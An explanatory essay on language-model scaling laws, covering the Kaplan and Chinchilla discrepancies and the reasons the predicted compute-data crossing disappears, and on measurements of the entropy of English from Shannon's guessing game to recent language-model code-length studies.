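The output layer, the last part of a model, turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out when they counted a model's size and computation. This hardly matters in a large model, but in a small one the output layer can account for most of the computation. The largest model that Porian and colleagues trained was 174 times the size of the smallest when they counted the output layer, and about 2,500 times when they did not. Leaving it out therefore made the best model size appear to grow much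 faster than it did.

The warmup also distorted the results for small models. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens in every run, more than the smallest models should have been trained on in total, so these models needed extra text just to finish it. Larger compute budgets didn't have this problem, so the best number of tokens grew slowly with budget, and it seemed that nearly all the additional computation should go toward making models larger.

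Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann and colleagues had thought this correction essential. Tuning the batch size and other settings closed the remaining gap, even with a constant learning rate. The resulting rule also predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's for the same compute budget. Porian and colleagues chose these settings in runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could favor the ratio Chinchilla used, but they examined this and concluded that the effect was probably small.

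Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and used it to simulate 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens and their positions into numbers. The simulated runs gave an exponent of 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, although the underlying rule had an exponent near 0.5. To check this, they trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

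Estimates from 2026 still differ on whether model size and training data should grow at exactly the same rate. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) supports growth of model size as C^0.5, both in the Chinchilla data and in the separate Farseer family of models. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the ratio of tokens to parameters falls as C^−0.11, and two estimates that assume no particular formula for the loss give exponents of −0.14 and −0.15. These estimates imply that model size grows as about C^0.56 to C^0.58. At 2 × 10^25 operations, they put the optimum at 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 380.

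*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the method of fitting parabolas, which many later studies adopted. It also examines cases where the exponents for size and data differ more than they did in the original study. None of these estimates supports a return to the 2020 exponent of 0.73.

### Why the crossing disappears

The crossing depended on the amount of training text, D, growing slowly with compute, C. If D grows as C^0.50 instead of C^0.27, the 2020 data curve falls as C^(−0.095 × 0.50), or C^−0.0475. The compute curve falls as C^−0.050, so the two are almost parallel.

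With 20 tokens per parameter, 10,000 PF-days is enough to train a model with 85 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. The data curve then gives a minimum loss of 1.39 nats, well below the 1.68 that the compute curve predicts. Under the old rule, the two values were practically equal at this budget. The curves now cross at about 10^37 PF-days and a loss of 0.04 nats, far outside any range where the fits could be meaningful.

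Small changes still move this point by a large amount. With the exponent of 0.103 from the 2020 joint fit, the data curve falls as C^−0.0515, slightly faster than the compute curve, and the lines never cross as computation grows. With the falling token ratio in *Skaling*, they cross at about 10^12 PF-days, still 100 million times the budget Kaplan and colleagues named.

These calculations are only illustrative, because they change one rule and keep the other 2020 constants. A better division of the budget should also lower the loss for a given amount of computation, and the data curve comes from runs with some of the same faults. The Chinchilla formula offers a cleaner argument because it describes size and data together:

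L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

For an infinitely large model, the term A/N^α disappears, which leaves the formula's data curve, E + B/D^β. Any real model has a finite number of parameters, so its A/N^α is greater than zero and its loss lies above that curve. The compute curve is the lowest value of the same formula at each compute budget, so it cannot fall below the data curve, whatever the constants. In 2020, by contrast, Kaplan and colleagues had fitted the compute curve, the data curve and the rule for model size separately, so the three were not guaranteed to be consistent.

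The formula also determines how far apart the curves stay. At the best division of a budget, moving a little computation from size to text brings no gain, which requires

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Since the refitted α and β are nearly equal (0.348 and 0.366), about half of an efficient run's reducible loss comes from limited model size and half from limited text, at every compute budget. After subtracting the floor E, the compute curve and the data curve for the same runs both fall as C^−0.178, so they are exactly parallel on logarithmic axes and can't cross.

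The next table shows the reducible loss of four models in nats per token, calculated with the refitted constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. The last two models are hypothetical and use the same amount of computation, 1.8 × 10^24 operations.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.182 |
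| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.157 |
| Model at the 2020 crossing | 1.2 trillion | 250 billion | 0.030 | 0.141 | 0.172 |
| Same budget, best division | 130 billion | 2.3 trillion | 0.066 | 0.063 | 0.128 |

With these constants, more than four-fifths of the reducible loss at the crossing would come from training the model on too little text. A developer could reach a lower loss with the same compute by training a model about a ninth of the size on nine times as many tokens.

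A formula of this kind rules out the contradiction by construction, even where it predicts the loss badly, so its consistency does not prove that it is right. The joint formula for size and data in the 2020 paper also rules out the contradiction, because it always predicts a higher loss for a finite model than for an infinite one. Only the separate compute curve created the conflict.

### Did the trend change, or was it wrong from the start?

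The later corrections suggest that at least some of the 2020 trends were never accurate. Henighan and colleagues had treated the trends as accurate at the scales tested and expected a change later, when models came close to learning everything in their data.

For the rule on model size, the evidence strongly favors a faulty measurement as the explanation. Porian and colleagues used roughly the same amounts of computation as Kaplan and colleagues, but with corrected methods they found an exponent near 0.50. If the true exponent were 0.73 and changed to 0.50 only at larger scales, they should still have found 0.73 in their small models. Henighan and colleagues found similar exponents to Kaplan's for images, but this is weak independent support because, as Porian and colleagues point out, the image study also left out the output layer and used a long warmup.

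In experiments by Porian and colleagues, two errors in the 2020 method nearly cancelled, so the compute curve it produced almost matched the one from their tuned runs. The long warmup and large batches made the losses too high, while leaving out the output layer made the computation look smaller than it was. The 2020 compute curve may therefore have been about right within the range of the experiments, even though the rule for model size was not.

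Beyond that range, a pure power law and a law with a floor soon diverge. A chart in *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post from 2022, compares the 2020 compute curve with the Chinchilla formula. The plotted equations give 2.35 and 2.34 nats at 10^21 operations, but 1.67 and 1.91 at 10^24, close to the budget of the predicted crossing. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different text and tokenizers. A reader commented on the post that the new law apparently resolved the contradiction.

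Hoffmann and colleagues saw the compute curve bend. When they fitted straight lines to the first, middle and last thirds of their most efficient runs, the slopes differed, with smaller returns to computation at larger scales. This could be the switch that Henighan and colleagues predicted. Enlarging a model makes it learn faster from each token and lowers the loss it could eventually reach. If the gain in speed stops first, progress continues at the slower rate set by the data curve.

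But any power law with a positive constant bends on logarithmic axes, even without a switch. Porian and colleagues attribute the difference from the straight line of 2020 partly to how computation was counted and partly to the larger budgets in the DeepMind study, where losses were closer to the floor. A power law with a constant fitted their own tuned runs well and correctly predicted the loss of a larger run. Its exponent was about 0.1, twice that of the 2020 compute curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) likewise reports that leaving out the constant makes the fits much worse and the exponents far too small. Pearce and Song report that fitting a pure power law to their simulated runs gives exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, near the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before correcting for batch size.

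The data curve may have had the wrong slope too. Runs on small datasets stopped early, probably while the learning rate was still high, which may have raised their losses more than those of runs on large datasets. The true curve would then be flatter than the published one, and additional text would help less than the 2020 fit suggests.

It remains an open question whether very large models learn nearly everything from a single pass, as Henighan and colleagues centrally claimed. The 2020 data curve came from training with as many passes as helped, whereas the B/D^β term in the Chinchilla formula describes a single pass. Hoffmann and colleagues never repeated their data, and Porian and colleagues repeated very little of theirs, so neither study measured what further passes would add. A direct test would be to train well-tuned models of increasing size on a fixed collection of text, with one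 pass and with many, and check whether the gap between the two losses shrinks towards zero as the models grow.

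## How has the entropy of English been measured, and does it have a fixed value?

The loss at the 2020 crossing point is about 0.57 bits per character on WebText2. To judge whether English could be that predictable, we need estimates of its entropy that do not depend on scaling laws. Researchers have made such estimates since 1951, first by asking people to predict text and later by using programs.

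### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), started from tables of letter frequencies. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.70 bits. Their actual frequencies lower this to 4.14 bits, the frequencies of letter pairs to 3.56, and those of triples to about 3.3. Shannon had no tables for longer strings, so he used word frequencies, which gave 2.62 bits per letter. Grammar and meaning reduce the uncertainty further, but frequency tables don't capture them. English speakers know them implicitly, so Shannon turned to a human guesser.

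The guesser sees the start of an unfamiliar passage and keeps guessing the next character, which can be any of the 26 letters or a space, until they get it right. The experimenter records the number of guesses. In one 102-character passage, the guesser got 79 characters right on the first guess and needed more than five guesses for only 8.

The list of guess counts has the same entropy as the passage, because a perfect copy of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the passage from the list. If the list begins 1, 1, 5, the copy would use their first guess for each of the first two characters and their fifth guess for the third. The list is easier to analyse than the passage because most of its entries are 1.

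Let qᵢ be the share of characters that the guesser finds on guess number i. Shannon proved that for an ideal guesser the entropy per character, F, lies between two sums:

Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The shares alone do not fix F, because they are averages over many positions in the text. Take an example that Shannon drew as a diagram, with 60% of characters found on the first guess, 20% on the second, 5% each on the third and fourth, and 2.5% each on the fifth to eighth. The upper bound assumes that every position has exactly these odds, which gives 1.87 bits. The lower bound assumes a mixture of positions that produces the same averages with as little uncertainty as possible:

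| Share of positions | Equally likely characters at each | Bits at each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 4 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 8 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Total | | | 1.10 |

English fits neither assumption, because the odds differ between positions (the first letter of a word is harder to guess than the last) and the possible letters at a given position are seldom equally likely. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney used a simple letter-based program to study where the true value falls between the bounds. Applied to Shannon's results, the simulations suggest an entropy below about 1.1 bits per character.

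For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 samples of 15 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The guesser worked through each sample from its first letter, with frequency tables and a dictionary to hand, and then did a similar test with 100 letters of context. In that test, 80 of 100 first guesses were right. The bounds, in bits per character, include these values, of which the first two rows come from frequency tables:

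| Letters of context | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

More context cannot raise the true entropy, so the rise between 7 and 14 letters must be sampling error. Each row from the experiment is based on only 100 predictions.

The upper bound of 1.3 is more reliable than the lower bound of 0.6. Apart from sampling error, the upper bound holds however badly the person guesses, because poor guesses only spread out the counts and raise it. Poor guesses also raise the lower bound, which may then exceed the true entropy, so the 0.6 depends on how well one person guessed. Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the slack in the formula more than made up for human error. Thomas Cover and Roger King later called the lower figure only a lower bound to an upper bound.

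Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English has an entropy of about one bit per letter once context reaches 100 letters. Newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder to guess. Shannon expected paragraphs and chapters to add more structure, but warned that at such lengths the figures become more erratic and depend more on the type of text.

### Bets and a larger guessing experiment

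A guess count shows which character the guesser thought most likely, but not by how much. In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978), Cover and King asked people to bet instead. Before each character, the bettor divides all their capital among the 27 symbols. The stake on the right symbol pays 27 to 1, and the bettor loses the rest. As Debowski (2018) writes the rule, a bettor who has put a fraction b on the right character goes from capital Sₙ to

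Sₙ₊₁ = 27 × b × Sₙ

Starting with a capital of 1, the estimate of the entropy after n characters is

log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂ Sₙ

Someone who always has half their capital on the right character multiplies it by 13.5 each time, so the entropy estimate is 4.75 − 3.75, or 1 bit. Substituting the first formula into the second shows that the estimate is the average of −log₂ b. This is the same as a language model's loss in bits, except that a person supplies the probabilities. In the long run, this average cannot fall below the entropy.

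Twelve people bet on up to 75 characters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, and their results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits. A weighted average of all their bets scored 1.25 bits, better than any single bettor. In a second experiment, two people bet on 220 characters of a popular psychology book and scored 1.26 and 1.30 bits. The twelve bettors' results differed entirely because of skill, since they all bet on the same text. The best score is the most informative about the text, but 75 characters are a very small sample of a book. Mahoney adds that betting is tedious and that people tend to set some probabilities artificially high, which makes the estimate too high.

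The samples in these experiments were tiny. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment Using Mechanical Turk*, point out that Shannon's only subject was his wife, who made about 1,600 predictions. Other small experiments with Shannon's method had given 1.6 bits or more. Ren and colleagues also tried betting, but most participants gave up setting odds on 27 symbols for each prediction, so the researchers returned to the guessing game.

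Ren and colleagues recruited 683 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected 172,954 predictions on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Participants had as many guesses for a sentence as it had characters, so most ran out before the end. Up to the 70th character, each position averaged about 1,950 predictions, compared with Shannon's 100. The lowest upper bound in the data was 1.41 bits, at the 70th character. They then fitted a curve to the results and extended it to unlimited context, which gave 1.22 bits.

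They resampled their data and found that an estimate may need about 1,000 predictions at each context length to stabilize, and that smaller samples can give values that are too low. A sample of 100 predictions includes few of the rare cases where a character takes ten or twenty guesses, so the text looks more predictable than it is. Shannon's figure of 1.3 may therefore be too low even as a measure of how well his guesser could predict the text.

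In the online experiment, Ren and colleagues could not check how well participants knew English or stop them from searching for the sentences on the web. Their figure of 1.22 is also an extrapolation. If it is correct, it is an upper bound on the entropy of newspaper prose, and how close it is to the true value depends on how well people can predict text.

### Programs as predictors

A program can make millions of predictions and assign a probability to each. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) built a model at IBM that predicted each word from the two before it. They trained it on 583 million words of news, encyclopedias, novels, legal records and office correspondence, and tested it on the Brown Corpus, which contains about a million words from 500 documents published in 1961.

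The model scored 1.75 bits per character over 5.96 million characters. Predicting the words accounted for 1.61 bits, and the rest came from spelling out unknown words and predicting capital letters and spaces. Unlike the human experiments, this test covered all 95 printable characters. Brown and colleagues stressed that the model must use no information about the test text. Even restricting it to characters that occur in that text, the Brown Corpus, would have lowered the score and made the bound invalid.

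With so much text, sampling error hardly matters, and the result is a valid but loose upper bound on the entropy of that corpus. It is loose because a model that uses only two words of context cannot capture the structure of a sentence, let alone an argument. Brown and colleagues themselves called the idea "almost moronic" as linguistics.

Compression gives the same kind of bound. Arithmetic coding can use any model's predictions to encode each character in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that character. A file's compressed size therefore measures how well the model predicts it. Standard programs of the time predicted English poorly, and the Unix program compress needed 4.43 bits per character for the Brown Corpus.

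Teahan and Cleary (1996) asked in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* how much of the gap between people and machines came from testing them differently. Their compressor, PPM, counts which characters have followed each string of up to five characters and blends the counts for strings of different lengths. They reduced the text to 27 symbols, as in the human experiments, and tested the program on the last chapter of Shannon's book, which has 46,137 characters.

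Without prior training, PPM needed 2.40 bits per character. After training on the rest of the book and Malone's five later volumes about Jefferson, it needed 1.60. Replacing frequent pairs of letters such as "th" with single symbols lowered this to 1.49, and adding Jefferson's own writings to the training text lowered it to 1.46. On the short passage that Cover and King had used, PPM scored 1.73, which was within the range of individual bettors but well above their combined score of 1.25.

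These are upper bounds on the entropy of the chapter, and they don't rely on human skill. They do depend on what the predictor has read. Knowledge of the author and subject lowered the bound for the same chapter by more than a third.

The measured entropy also depends on the text. With the same settings and no training, PPM compressed the King James Bible to 1.46 bits per character, Malone's six volumes to 1.54, Jane Austen's novels to 1.60 and the Brown Corpus, which mixes 500 sources, to 1.90. Teahan and Cleary quote Cover and King's view that English comes from many sources and that "each source has its own characteristic entropy". On that view, "the entropy of English" means the entropy of a particular collection of text.

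The crossing's 0.57 bits is lower than every estimate in these experiments, including Shannon's 0.6. The recalculated crossings are all lower too, with losses of 1.42 to 1.77 nats per token, or 0.48 to 0.59 bits per character. This does not refute the conjecture, because Shannon's lower bound is not firm, and GPT-3 later scored 0.53 bits per byte on the background sections of patents. Shannon's guesser also saw at most 100 letters, while the models of 2020 could use up to 1,024 tokens, or about 4,400 characters. If the entropy of text keeps falling as context grows, estimates made with the longer context should be lower.

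### Hilberg's conjecture

Many readers assumed that the entropy levels off near Shannon's figure for 100 letters. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fit a pattern in which the entropy of the next character keeps falling, roughly as one over the square root of the context length. If that pattern continued, the entropy would approach zero.

Shannon's measurements are too coarse to distinguish between the two, because there are no data between 15 and 100 letters. Over that range the upper bound falls by 38% and the lower bound by 50%, while Hilberg's rule requires a fall of 61%. A drop from 1.65 bits to 0.64 would satisfy the rule and stay within the bounds at both ends, but a much smaller drop followed by a plateau would also stay within the bounds.

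If the entropy per character fell towards zero, long texts would still contain information, but each new character would add less and less on average. Suppose the entropy is 1 bit per character at 100 characters and follows Hilberg's rule. Summed over all characters, the entropy of a text of N characters is then about 20 × √N bits. A novel of a million characters would contain about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, compared with 125 kilobytes at a constant 1 bit per character.

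Testing the rule requires much longer contexts than people can handle in a guessing game. In 2016, Takahira and colleagues compressed very long texts, mostly news articles, and measured how the number of bits per character fell as the text grew. Cagnetta and colleagues report the exponent of the decline in that study as 0.23, less than half of Hilberg's 0.5.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, see a problem with this approach because a general-purpose compressor has to learn English from the file. Its bits per character fall partly because it is still learning spelling and common words, so the fall is a poor measure of how far apart related parts of a text can be. A language model has already learned English, so the effect of context is easier to isolate.

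### Code lengths up to ten thousand characters

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, physicists at Princeton, used language models to play Shannon's game. They gave each model the start of a real text and recorded the probability it assigned to the next token. They call −log₂ of this probability the code length. The average code length is the loss at one context length.

They used four models:

- OLMo 2 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI
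- Llama 3.2 1B, from Meta
- Qwen3 8B, from Alibaba
- a model with 1.7 billion parameters that they trained themselves on part of an open dataset called DCLM, with at least a hundred times less text than the others had

The main test text was C4, a filtered collection of web pages. Each curve is an average across 30,000 documents of at least 4,096 tokens (about 20,000 characters), though their own model could use only 2,048 tokens.

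At 100 characters, the code lengths fall within Shannon's bounds. They keep falling slowly out to around 10,000 characters, where none of the models shows a plateau on web text. The four models differ considerably below 100 characters, but three of them agree almost perfectly beyond 1,000. The decline is much slower than Hilberg's rule suggests, but Scheibner and colleagues consider it consistent with an entropy that eventually falls to zero.

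English Wikipedia shows a similar decline. But code lengths for poetry from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, are clearly higher and seem to reach a real plateau. The evidence for poetry is thinner, with 6,220 stretches of text compared with more than 60,000 from each of the other two collections, and the measurements stop at 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 characters.

Scheibner and colleagues found that two effects each account for about half of the decline. As the context grows, more tokens become almost certain, and the uncertainty of the others slowly falls. In the model they trained, predictions from short contexts came close to their final quality early in training, while predictions from long contexts improved much more slowly. A better-trained model might therefore show a steeper decline at long range.

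A falling code length is only indirect evidence about the entropy, because a model may use distant text to recover information that a perfect predictor would already have found nearby. Scheibner and colleagues therefore looked for long-range structure without a model, by counting how often each pair of characters occurs a given distance apart. In C4, one character gives a small but measurable amount of information about another thousands of characters away. This information falls slowly, as the distance to the power −0.12. In Wikipedia it is weaker and seems to drop faster beyond about 1,000 characters.

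Such correlations do not require the two places to be directly related, since everything in a document may depend on a shared factor such as its topic. Reading further then helps by identifying the topic more precisely. Once the topic is known, the code length should level off at the entropy of text on that topic. Scheibner and colleagues accept this as an alternative, but argue that without a visible plateau, the remaining entropy would have to be under half a bit per character.

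Two features of the method also complicate the results. First, the C4 passages start near the beginning of a document, so tokens with long contexts also come late in long web pages. If the later parts of such pages are more repetitive, the code length would fall for that reason too. Wikipedia is less affected because the researchers cut its long articles into several separate stretches. Second, the models were trained on different text from the test collections. Cagnetta and colleagues note that a model trained on one collection cannot be expected to converge to the entropy of another. Scheibner and colleagues likewise leave open whether poetry differs from web text in this way or is just less familiar to the models.

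### A floor fitted to the same curves

De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, interpreted the same measurements differently. De Giuli read the values off the published charts by hand and fitted them with a formula from a theory of random grammars.

In this theory, each document has its own variant of the grammar of the language, with some rules switched on and others off. A reader does not know the variant in advance, and each rule that appears for the first time reveals one switch. New rules become rarer as the text goes on. If K tokens contain about K^a different rules, where a is less than one, then the rate of new ones falls as K^(a − 1). The uncertainty about the next token falls with it, towards the uncertainty that remains for a reader who knows the variant:

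code length = floor + (falling term proportional to K^(a − 1))

The theory accounts for the falling term. It does not predict the floor, which De Giuli expects to include choices such as those between synonyms and leaves as a constant to fit. The fits give these values:

| Model | Text | Floor (nats per token) | Floor (bits per character) | Exponent of the falling term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | C4 | 2.35 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
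| OLMo 2 1B | C4 | 2.40 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 8B | C4 | 2.48 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| DCLM 1.7B | C4 | 2.70 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Wikipedia | 2.20 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Poetry | 3.28 | 1.20 | 0.67 |

The bits per character here are calculated from the nats per token and average token lengths that Scheibner and colleagues list. De Giuli's paper pairs the values 0.71, 0.76 and 0.84 with different models, which does not match its own figures in nats.

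Both readings fit because the curves are nearly flat at long range. In the simplest form of the formula, with the constants for OLMo 2 on C4, the falling term is about 0.04 bits per character at 1,000 characters and 0.01 at 10,000. De Giuli puts the noise in the digitised data at about 0.02 bits. The next table compares calculated values from this curve with those from a power law that has no floor and matches the curve at 1,000 and 10,000 characters.

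| Context (characters) | Curve with a floor of 0.72 | Power law without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| 3,000 | 0.738 | 0.743 |
| 10,000 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| 100,000 | 0.722 | 0.701 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.720 | 0.675 |

Within the range of the experiment, the two curves differ by about 0.005 bits, far less than the noise. Even at 100,000 characters they would be only 0.02 bits apart. But one curve levels off at 0.72, while the other falls toward zero so slowly that halving its value would take about 10^18 times as much context.

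The choice of formula also changes how fast the decline appears to be. In this example, the exponent between 1,000 and 10,000 characters is 0.017 without a floor and 0.64 with one, because the formula with a floor describes only the small part of the code length that is still falling. The scaling laws of 2020 had the same problem.

Some details give reason to doubt that the fitted floors are the entropy of the text. For Llama and Qwen, the measured values keep falling over the last fivefold increase in context, where the fitted curve is already nearly flat. De Giuli also adjusted some of the fits by hand to match the data at long range. The strongest evidence is that the four floors for C4 range from 0.71 to 0.84 bits, although the text is the same. The model with the least training has the highest floor, so at least part of each floor reflects the model.

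GPT-3, a larger model, scored 0.60 bits per byte on English Wikipedia, which is below OLMo 2's fitted floor of 0.69 bits per character. The comparison is not exact, because the samples differed and GPT-3 may have seen some of its test text in training. Still, the lower score makes it hard to treat 0.69 as the entropy of Wikipedia.

The case that entropy falls to zero is no stronger. Under Hilberg's rule, entropy would fall tenfold between 100 and 10,000 characters, to at most 0.13 bits if it started within Shannon's bounds. No predictor has come close to that, and the models' code lengths remain at about 0.7 or higher. Code lengths are only upper bounds, however, so the true entropy could be much lower.

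Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, avoided using a model's predictions. The study counts how often strings of each length recur in long novels and infers how quickly the number of possible strings grows with length. If the entropy per character were constant, the logarithm of this number would grow in proportion to length in the long run. Over the lengths that can be studied, a slower-growing part dominates, and Tanaka-Ishii could not reliably separate the proportional part from it. A power of the logarithm of length fits the slower part as well as, and often better than, the power law that Hilberg's idea implies. Tanaka-Ishii considers it an open question whether the entropy rate of natural language is above zero.

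### How context sets the slope of the data curve

The drop in entropy with longer context may also explain how quickly more training text lowers the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the slope of the curve of loss against the amount of training text from two properties of a text collection, both defined without reference to a particular model.

One is how fast the entropy of the next token falls as the context length n grows. They assume that the gap between this entropy and its limit shrinks as n^−γ. The other is how fast correlations between tokens weaken with distance. For every pair of tokens, they compare how often the two occur n places apart with how often this would happen by chance, and take the strongest pattern in the resulting table. The strength of that pattern falls as n^−β.

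The derivation has three steps:

- A sample of P tokens gives only approximate frequencies, with random errors of about P^−½. A model can learn to use text n places back only if the correlation at that distance is stronger than this noise.
- Setting n^−β equal to P^−½ gives the longest usable context, which grows as P^(1/(2β)).
- If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that range, its loss is close to the entropy at that context length. The part of the loss above the limit then falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

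More data therefore lowers the loss mainly by letting the model use more of the preceding text. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. To measure γ, they trained models on increasing amounts of each collection until the losses at short context lengths stopped changing. Different kinds of model gave nearly the same result, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

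| Collection | γ | β | Predicted exponent of the data curve | Gain in usable context from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 3.7 times |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 3.4 times |

The predicted exponents agreed with the measured learning curves on both collections, even though the predictions were not fitted to those curves. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.095 is lower, but it came from different text and a single model size. A more detailed test also supported the theory. Loss follows a different curve at each context length as data grows, and these curves nearly coincided when Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled them using only γ and β.

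The agreement covers contexts of a few tens of tokens, the most that the models could use with the data available. It is unknown whether it extends to trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens. On WikiText, correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the value of β in the table applies only below that.

The theory predicts the slope of the data curve, but its floor is an unknown constant. The theory also suggests another reason why the curve might bend. On web text, the entropy appears to fall much more slowly beyond 1,000 characters than at short range. Once models have enough data to use contexts of that length, extending the context further helps less, so the loss should fall more slowly even if it is still well above any floor. Slower decay of correlations would counteract this, because each increase in data would then extend the usable context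 further.

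## Is the floor fitted to language models the entropy of language?

A scaling law with a constant term gives another estimate of the entropy of text, which is the loss the fitted curve approaches as model size and data grow without limit. DeepMind's 2022 fit gave 1.69 nats per token. Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had conjectured almost the same value, 1.7 nats, from the crossing. The match is a coincidence, and it depended on a fitting program that stopped too early.

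### How far can 0.57 bits per character be compared with Shannon?

The scaling laws cross at a loss of 1.7 nats per token. On WebText2, this is 0.57 bits per character, just under Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits for 100 letters of context.

Shannon's passages came from one biography and used only 26 letters and a space. WebText2 consists of web pages with capitals, digits and punctuation, which add uncertainty. The models also had far more context than Shannon's guesser, which makes text easier to predict. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences, so a gap of 0.03 bits is not evidence for or against the floor being the entropy of language.

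Shannon's bounds are also too wide for a strict test. At 4.3 characters per token, 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character is 1.79 to 3.87 nats per token. The 2020 compute curve falls from the top of that range to the bottom as compute grows about five-million-fold, from about 0.0005 to 2,800 PF-days. A crossing at almost any of those budgets would have seemed to agree with Shannon. The comparison therefore shows little more than that 1.7 nats is a plausible value for the entropy of English.

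### Why the method worked for small images

Henighan and colleagues estimated the entropy from a fitted constant instead of the point where two trends cross, assuming that an unlimited transformer could model the data exactly. They trusted the compute trends more than the model-size trends for this estimate, because a size trend is only meaningful if every model has trained to convergence, and their largest models had not.

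For images, the data trend and the compute trend each have a constant, which provides a check on the result. The two constants agree to within about 0.5%, at 2,013 and 2,023 nats for images of 16 by 16 pixels and 599 and 602 nats for images of 8 by 8 pixels. This is good evidence that the extrapolation was stable, but weaker evidence that the constant is the entropy, because all the models were transformers and a weakness of that design would raise both constants.

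The image models had also come close to their floors, so the curves did not have to be extended far. The table shows the reducible loss remaining at 1 PF-day of compute, according to the fitted curves. The text row uses the refitted Chinchilla constants.

| Data | Fitted floor | Reducible loss at 1 PF-day | Reducible loss as a share of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 by 8 pixels | 602 nats per image | 4 to 6 | 1% |
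| Images, 16 by 16 pixels | 2,023 nats per image | 43 | 2% |
| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 6,806 nats per image | 440 | 6% |
| DeepMind's text | 1.82 nats per token | 0.75 | 42% |

For language, Henighan and colleagues fitted a power law with no constant term to the results of the GPT-3 models. They wrote that even the largest language models did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language.

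### Chinchilla's constant and its refit

Less than two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gave an estimate of 1.69 nats per token for its constant E, which is meant to be the loss of the best possible predictor. In the derivation, this predictor uses no more than a set number of earlier tokens, and its loss is an average over DeepMind's own collection of text. During training, 45% of that text came from a collection of web pages called MassiveWeb, 30% from books, 10% from C4, 10% from news, 4% from computer code and 1% from Wikipedia.

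In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether 1.69 agreed with the standard estimates of the entropy of English. Another replied that it might equal the true entropy, but that this was a conjecture, because models might never learn some aspects of language, however large they were. The first reader then converted the constant to 0.595 bits per character and said this matched Shannon's range well.

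The reader's conversion mistakenly uses 4.09 as the number of characters per token. That figure is the number of bits per character after tokenization, which the reader had found compresses English to about 51% of its original 8 bits per character. The result is still plausible because English happens to average about four characters per token.

The constant was also wrong. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original value is about four standard errors lower. Including the five outlying runs raised the estimate to 1.89, with a standard error of 0.04. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also found 1.82, but it fitted the same data, so it supports the calculation without being independent evidence. The standard errors also don't include any error from choosing the wrong formula.

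A rough 95% interval for the refitted constant is 1.76 to 1.88, which excludes both 1.69 and 1.7. The near-perfect match with the crossing therefore disappears when the fitting program runs to the end.

Even a correct value of 1.69 would not have confirmed the conjecture, because DeepMind used different text and a different tokenizer. Its 1.69 nats per token would be 0.61 bits per character if its tokens averaged 4.0 characters, and 0.53 if they averaged 4.6. The mixture of text matters too. Chinchilla scored 0.34 bits per byte on GitHub code and 0.86 on Hacker News discussions, so a collection with more code and less discussion would probably have a lower floor.

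The two numbers also differ because 1.7 nats is the loss that a model with about a trillion parameters and a finite amount of text should reach, while E is a limit that no finite model reaches. By the refitted formula, the loss of the model at the crossing would still be 0.17 nats above that limit on DeepMind's text.

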